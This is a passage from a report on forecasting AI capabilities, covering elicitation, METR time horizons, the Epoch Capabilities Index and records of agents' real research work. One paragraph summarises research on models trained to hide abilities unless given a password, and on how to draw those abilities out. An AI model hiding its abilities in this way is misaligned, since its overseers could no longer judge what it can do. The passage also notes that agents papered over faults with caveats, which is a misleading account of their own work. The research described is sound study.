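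The evidence so far suggests that training mostly makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve. It also suggests that training lets them solve some new problems, though losses on other problems can hide this. Yue, Chen and their colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about what much longer training would do for the largest models.

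Better reliability can still amount to a new capability for users, and a forecaster can anticipate it by sampling the earlier model a few hundred times. The forecast should be modest, because the model in the table could solve 69% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, but after 450 steps of training it solved only 28% in a single attempt.

### Tasks that require a series of actions

Reinforcement learning might add more when a model can use tools, since an agent can find information it could never guess. For instance, an agent may have to search for a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality. If a test allows only one search, extra attempts won't help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of searches and the number of attempts in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*

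Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of the director type, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. It solved 81, compared with 77 for the original model. They interpret this as a real extension of what the agent can do. But the two models differed on only six questions, with the trained model solving five of them and the original solving one. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other did not.

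Zhai and colleagues have firmer evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation. A version that learned from expert examples of the same 200 questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this version could not, and failed one that it solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly made the agent use the more successful of its existing strategies more often.

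### Predicting coding agents from base models

Repeated attempts can fail to reveal a hidden ability. Base models usually can't write the commands needed to operate an agent's tools, so they score near zero on bug-fixing tests no matter how many attempts they get. After further training, some of the same models fix most of the bugs.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Before They Can Solve*. They collected successful runs by stronger agents and reran each task's tests after every change to the code to find the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a base model everything in the run before that change and measured how much probability it assigned to the successful change, whether it could pick that change out from ones that failed, and whether any of its own attempts to continue passed the tests. Like the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used,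 the earlier steps make the task easy enough for differences between weak models to show.

The researchers compared ten base models with the versions that developers had trained further. The three measures, calculated from runs on a separate benchmark, ranked the base models in nearly the same order as the finished models' bug-fixing scores did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. HumanEval, a familiar test of short programs, had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to put the models in the wrong order.

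Because developers train their models differently, Yu and colleagues also gave three base models identical further training. Before this training, the models completed 13%, 35% and 47% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts when given the earlier steps. After it, they fixed 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the bugs, respectively, without help.

Ten models are a small sample, and the method has the same limits as the proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues. It ranks models but does not predict their scores, and it needs successful runs by an agent that can already do the task.

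### How little training brings an ability out

Another sign of a hidden ability is that very little training reveals it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is far too little to teach a subject, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

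*Bits That Count* measures how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Both methods need examples of the task done correctly. A small gain from a few examples may come only from learning the answer format, but if the model lacked only the format, developers can easily supply it.

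### Using elicitation to test a forecast

To test whether an ability is close, a forecaster can let a current model try the task many times, give it part of a solution, or fine-tune it on a few examples. If the model then succeeds more often than it would by guessing, a near-term gain is well supported, because developers know ways to make such successes more frequent. For example, if an agent fixes a difficult kind of bug in only 2% of its attempts, a user with good tests can already get a fix by paying for many attempts, and a developer can reward the successful ones in training. The forecast then moves from step 4 to step 1 on the five-step scale, since it predicts only that the agent will do the same task more reliably and cheaply.

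This reasoning fails when nobody can recognise a success, as in choosing which product to build. The verifier in Davidson and colleagues' mathematics example learned from 7,500 problems with known answers, but no such collection exists for product choice. One good idea among a model's hundred suggestions would also be little evidence of ability, since someone who knows nothing about the market might produce one in as many tries.

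On questions with few possible answers, a model's rare successes may be luck. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time. A forecaster should compare the model's success rate with the rate expected from guessing and read some of the successful solutions, as Yue and colleagues did. The problem is smaller in programming, where a random guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

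Failing to bring out an ability is weaker evidence than succeeding, because the forecaster may have used the wrong method. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. According to a summary of *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best, and showing the model a few examples or writing the beginning of its answer worked fairly well, but altering its internal signals as it ran did not. The researchers hid these abilities on purpose, so others may be easier or harder to find. Even so, a forecaster who has tried only a few prompts has little reason to conclude that an ability is years away.

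## Extending measured trends in time

Once an ability shows up in tests, forecasters can estimate how fast it is growing. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because the best systems often score near its maximum within a year or two. Forecasters therefore prefer scales with no ceiling, such as the widely used time horizon and Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures a time horizon

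METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. It wanted to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the coding systems of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had tasks easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest, so METR combined three. One has 66 small software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and RE-Bench has open-ended research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR put all 170 tasks on one scale by how long each takes a skilled person.

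METR's researchers then run a model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, the S-shape that forecasters also fit to benchmark scores. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the model's chance of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%.

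METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, it was only 27 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, with β about 0.58 if the logarithms are natural ones:

| Human time for the task | Success rate on the fitted curve |
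|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is very flat, so a "five-hour" model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. The actual results were also less orderly than the curve. Opus 4.5 did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, as a commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* points out, so length is clearly not the only thing that makes these tasks hard.

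In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour an AI system can replace at a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time a system can work unattended, but METR notes that systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. In the same note, METR gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

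To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log h = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>d,

where d is the release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and with natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693/β<sub>1</sub>. The 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

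### One starting point, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 88.6, partly because the mix of tasks had changed. The doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days on the new suite.

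Suppose a forecaster wants to know the longest horizon at the end of 2026, about 402 days after the release of Opus 4.5. The formula is

320 minutes × 2<sup>402/D</sup>,

where D is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019, TH1.1) | 2.0 | 22 hours |
| 109 days (since 2024, older suite) | 3.7 | 69 hours |
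| 88.6 days (since 2024, TH1.1) | 4.5 | 124 hours |

The slowest forecast is about three working days, and the fastest about three working weeks. The gap then widens quickly. Three years after Opus 4.5, the long-run trend gives about 250 hours (six working weeks), while the trend since 2024 gives about 28,000 hours (14 years of full-time work).

The measurements don't determine which window to use. A line from 2019 has more points, but the early ones come from models that nobody would now use for programming. The line from 2024 describes the methods that developers use today, but it is based on fewer models and a shorter period, so a temporary burst of progress would affect it more. Ajeya Cotra of METR faced this choice when she made her forecasts in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of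 the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, but soon felt that this was much too conservative.

One new model is rarely enough to show which trend is right. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. From the same 320-minute start, the slow trend gives roughly 7 hours for that month and the fast one roughly 10. The estimate was higher than both, but its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours included both. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was extremely noisy.

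The starting point is uncertain too. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is a wider gap than the one between the 22-hour and 124-hour forecasts. The Decoder reports that METR considers the top of that interval to be noise from having too few long tasks. A forecaster can reduce this uncertainty by starting from the fitted line, which averages the measurement errors of many models, instead of from the latest model.

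### Longer tasks for stronger models

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes in order to find the point where the model succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which is why the upper end of its interval was so high. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

METR published results from a newer suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially,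 while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. The same summary gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before this update. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 at that rate would give a time horizon of about 53 hours at the end of 2026, well inside the range in the table.

Adding longer tasks lets a suite measure more capable models again, but it makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Switching to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, and part of that drop came from the new tasks rather than the models. Before extending an old trend line with results from a new suite, a forecaster should check how older models score on the new tasks. METR can't always provide those scores, because companies withdraw old models. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that METR may skip some releases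 entirely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't require anyone to time human experts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical method behind it. Every model m has a capability C<sub>m</sub>, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D<sub>b</sub> and a slope α<sub>b</sub>. The expected score is

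score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Ho and colleagues estimated all of these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Researchers can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a rescaled version.

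The formula also shows why scores on a single benchmark flatten even when progress is steady. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2, the best model scores 50%, and capability rises by 0.55 units a year. The score will be 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three, so the yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to 6.

The rate of 0.55 units a year is the one that Ho and colleagues found for leading models, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. It is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To give the units some meaning, they compared capability with METR's horizons and found that

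horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

GPT-5, at 2.65 units, gets about three hours from this formula. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. At 0.55 units a year, horizons would grow 7.6-fold annually and double about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but its own footnote and the arithmetic give four.)

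Naively extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the formula is exponential. Over three years, the uncertainty in the yearly rate adds up to 0.66 units, which alone changes the horizon by a factor of 11. Even an error of 0.1 units, less than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, changes it by 45%. Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons projected this way far exceed those in companies' own records of research work.

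Models with similar index scores can also have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and lower than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A rise in the index therefore makes higher coding scores likely, but a developer that has concentrated on something else may not achieve them.

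As with horizons, the estimated speed of recent progress depends on which dates and models a forecaster includes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026 showed a larger change. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), progress on the company's benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

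That result includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), he accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at the old rate. The difference is large for a forecaster, because a jump raises the trend line once, while a steeper slope takes it increasingly far above the old trend. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine these possibilities.

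### Has the curve already begun to flatten?

No exponential trend continues forever, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like one. Ge and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, argued that the data supported a slowdown about as well as continued growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models and fitted the curve

h = γσ(δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub>),

where γ is a ceiling. Growth on this curve is fastest at the inflection point and slows from then on. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

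The curve fitted the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% error the same weight for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon then adds more to the total than predicting zero for GPT-4's four-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimise different things.

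The claim is easy to test because it implies a ceiling. An S-curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of just over two hours for the best systems of late 2025, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling of about four hours at most. Ge and colleagues' data ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out days before Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was above four hours, though with a wide uncertainty interval. For Opus 4.6, the lower bound of the interval was five hours.

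In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that this is a reason to expect one to flatten now. He notes that solar power forecasters predicted year after year that installations were about to level off, and that the United Nations did the same with falling birth rates. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail.

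Ge and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the simple curve that failed. They suggest that a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. When one starts to flatten, the other may still be climbing, so their product can look exponential throughout. Their fit puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that developers will keep finding new components before the existing ones level off. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too. June 2026 has now passed, and METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities, though a few months is a short time to detect a slowdown.

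Alexander would rather forecast the end of a trend from its causes, such as the supply of data centres. If nobody understands the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, which assumes that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Under the distribution he uses, a trend that has lasted t years ends within the next s years with probability

s/(t + s).

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes t seven years and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two years. This method requires choosing a starting date, which raises the same problem as choosing a window. Someone who thinks the present fast trend began in 2024 would set t at two years and get a 50% chance.

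### Artificial tasks and the people who timed them

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the measurements themselves tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes the missing "messy" features that Bengio and colleagues describe. In addition, software scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for mistakes.

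These differences can change the level of the trend alone, or both its level and its slope. Suppose a model's time horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. Both horizons then double at the same rate, and the horizon on real work lags by 3.3 doublings, which is about ten months at the fast rate and almost two years at the slow one. If the gap widens as tasks get longer, as it might when a project of several weeks involves more people and more changes of plan, the horizon on real work also grows more slowly.

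Some evidence suggests that slopes carry over better than levels, at least between technical tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to another benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. The horizons themselves are quite different:

| Model | METR, as reported by Lee | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 14.5 hours |
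| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

METR's figures double about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which is almost the same rate. Both tests consist of computing tasks, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

Witkin also complains that METR measured human times on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post with largely AI-written code, tests how much this could matter. For each task, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. If nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. When the reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in these times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic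 error as large as the spread between individuals could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task difficulty does change the slope. Suppose one model has a measured horizon of 1 hour and a later one has a horizon of 8 hours, which is three doublings. If the people who timed the hardest tasks were unusually skilled, and took 8 hours on work that would take a typical expert 16, the true growth was four doublings in the same period. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR. Witkin's criticism of the sample is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the doubling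 time.

### Are long tasks chains of shorter ones?

Even if the trend is accurate so far, it may change as it reaches longer tasks. Cotra asks whether a software task that takes several weeks is just a series of shorter ones. If it is, a model that can do each of the shorter tasks might complete the whole task much earlier than the trend implies.

A model can finish much longer projects if it can reliably check its work. Suppose a 160-hour project consists of 20 eight-hour pieces, and a model completes each piece half the time. With one attempt at each piece, its chance of finishing the project is about one in a million. If reliable tests show whether each piece works, the model can try again after a failure, and its chance of finishing rises to 53% with up to five attempts per piece and 98% with up to ten. On a project like this, the horizon could jump from eight hours to 160 hours with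 no improvement in the model.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. If each task were a simple chain of steps without retries, and every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the model would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and would complete 10% of 16-hour tasks. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, and its fitted curve gives a 33% success rate at 16 hours. The model therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the chain would predict. It may repair some of its mistakes on long tasks, or some tasks, whatever their length, may contain a step it can't do.

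Large projects may also not divide cleanly into parts. Someone has to decide how to split the work, and a poor decision in the first week may not show up in any test until the parts are combined. A forecaster who expects a sudden leap to tasks of several weeks should therefore be able to say who or what divides the project and how the agent would find out that a part is wrong. An agent translating a large program into another language can test its work against the old program, but a new product whose requirements are still changing has no such reference.

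### How far a trend can carry a forecast

A time-horizon trend applies most directly to step 2 of the five-step scale, which covers longer and harder cases of tasks that systems already do. The 40-hour programming task is a typical example. Leading systems will reach a 50% success rate on it in late summer 2026 if the fast trend from Opus 4.5 holds, and in summer 2027 if the slow trend does.

A forecaster can also use the trend for step 1, greater reliability, but progress may be disappointingly slow. If the success curve for Opus 4.5 shifts right and stays equally steep, success on one-hour tasks rises from 71% to 79% after one doubling of the horizon and to 89% after three. Reaching 99% takes about nine doublings, which is just over two years on the fast trend and almost five on the slow one. Developers might make the curve steeper by working on reliability directly, in which case success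 would reach 99% sooner.

Extending the trend to a neighbouring kind of task, at step 3, requires a separate supporting argument. The agreement between METR and WeirdML provides one for other well-defined computing tasks. For the project whose client keeps changing the goal, the forecaster would need measurements of work with those features. Company records are one source. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, found that success rates varied widely between kinds of research work.

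The trend can't be used to predict when AI systems will be able to do tasks at steps 4 and 5, because task length measures difficulty only among tasks of the kind METR tested. A founder may take only an afternoon to decide which product to build, but it doesn't follow that a system with a horizon of several weeks can make that decision.

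## How systems do on real work, compared with the trends

Most of the measurements behind the trends come from well-defined tasks that software can score. Lee points out that people in an office may not even agree on whether a task was done well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024 on several measures, but warns that it may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. To find out, forecasters need records of agents doing work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI and Google published such records in the autumn of 2026.

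### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI measured how often coding agents finished the tasks that its own researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, the share they finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In OpenAI's first report of this kind, in September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. The task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing its own tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could overstate the agents' success rate because messy work is more likely to end without a clear result. If a third of all tasks had no clear outcome and the agents had failed at every one of them, a 46% success rate on the rest would mean 31% overall. OpenAI updated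 its method for the November report, so a forecaster shouldn't join the two sets of figures into one trend.

Human help makes a large difference to these figures. In the September data, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day can both be true, because the 35% is for agents working alone, whereas the intern has a supervisor, and OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate.

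Results also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's report and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give these figures:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

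TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports figures for broader categories of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Someone who had looked only at coding benchmarks would probably not have predicted this order. Programming is one of the fields in which models have improved most, yet agents failed at writing inference code three times out of four. That code has to fit into a large system that has developed over time, which few benchmark tasks require. Some of the spread between task types may reflect task length, since the figures don't separate short tasks from long ones.

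The high score for technical questions fits what OpenAI's staff have noticed. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. At the rates in the table, a team that assigned equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks would see 52% succeed. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for each inference-code task, 66% would succeed, even with the same agents. The September report gives some reason to suspect such an effect, because monitoring and technical help, the two uses at which agents do best, were among those that grew notably between January and August. However, researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which would lower success rates. To separate these effects, OpenAI would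 have to run its March and October agents on the same tasks.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam quantifies his objection to time horizons projected from benchmarks. On his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% time horizons estimated from benchmarks are almost nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

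Those longer figures are extrapolations. Naam derives them from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. The last measurement he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so the extrapolation explains only part of the gap.

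Another part may come from whose time people count. METR's testers were skilled programmers who were new to the code, and an expert who knows the code can be much quicker. Suppose a tester needs five hours to fix a bug that the program's maintainer could fix in 30 minutes. An agent that fixes it has completed a five-hour task on METR's scale, but a company that counts its own experts' time would call it a 30-minute task. Naam accepts that this difference could be as large as tenfold and notes that the forecasters he criticises had allowed for it.

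If the full tenfold correction applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its classifier estimated the time a general programmer would take, the correction would be too large.

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the trend. At four months per doubling, a factor of 33 means a delay of 20 months, or about seven months if expert speed explains all but a factor of 3.3. Forecasters who extend METR's line to real work therefore need to know whether the gap is stable.

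### Is the gap growing?

Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers a single period and can't show growth, so his claim of slower growth depends on four months of data from one company.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. A forecaster can draw METR's kind of success curve through each month's two figures, treating the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale). The curves give these horizons:

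| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold in seven months. Relative to that growth, the gap between benchmarks and real work hardly changed at a 35% success rate, widened by about a quarter at 50% and more than doubled at 80%. OpenAI's own figures therefore support Naam at the success rate he chose, but anyone using 35% would have concluded that real work was keeping up.

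The 80% row is also the least certain, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Rounding in the published percentages would alone allow anything from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October. The horizon might have doubled, or it might have shrunk. (The 16 minutes in the table matches Naam's figure by coincidence, since his includes an upward adjustment.)

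Ambiguous requests affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten was impossible for anyone to complete, removing those requests would raise the October horizon from 2.2 to 3.0 hours at 50% success, a gain of about a third. At 80% success, it would rise from 16 to 26 minutes, a gain of about 60%. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it became. Slow growth at 80% may therefore reflect how researchers write their requests as well as the limits of the agents. The cause may not matter much to an employer who needs reliable results, though, because real requests will still be ambiguous.

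OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful even when they succeed well under 80% of the time. An expert who can quickly recognise a bad result loses little when an agent fails. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. By October, the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

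### Work that needs judgement

Coding tasks, even messy ones, usually produce something a person can run. METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

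The same account describes progress on evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Designs that clear this bar may still not be good enough for METR's researchers to use. As in the earlier disputes over scoring, the result depends on the rule. The designs score zero if only useful ones count but improve on a graded scale. Two ratings on a coarse scale are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

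AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a closer test of the same weakness. Princeton-led researchers asked two teams with unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to leading AI agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computation and model use. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The original teams reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

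The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers.

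They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Few of METR's tasks require careful use of a limited resource, according to the list Witkin quotes, so an agent could do very well on them without learning to manage a budget.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the logs show failures that don't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as ignoring explicit length limits.

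OpenAI's records contain little evidence about agents' judgement, because researchers seldom ask them to use it. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. The company instead asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on pre-training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that agents are beginning to contribute to research ideas when an expert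 is there to recognise a good one.

### How much improvement money can buy

In July 2026, METR tried another way of comparing agents with people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as that of labour or of running the agent.

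METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

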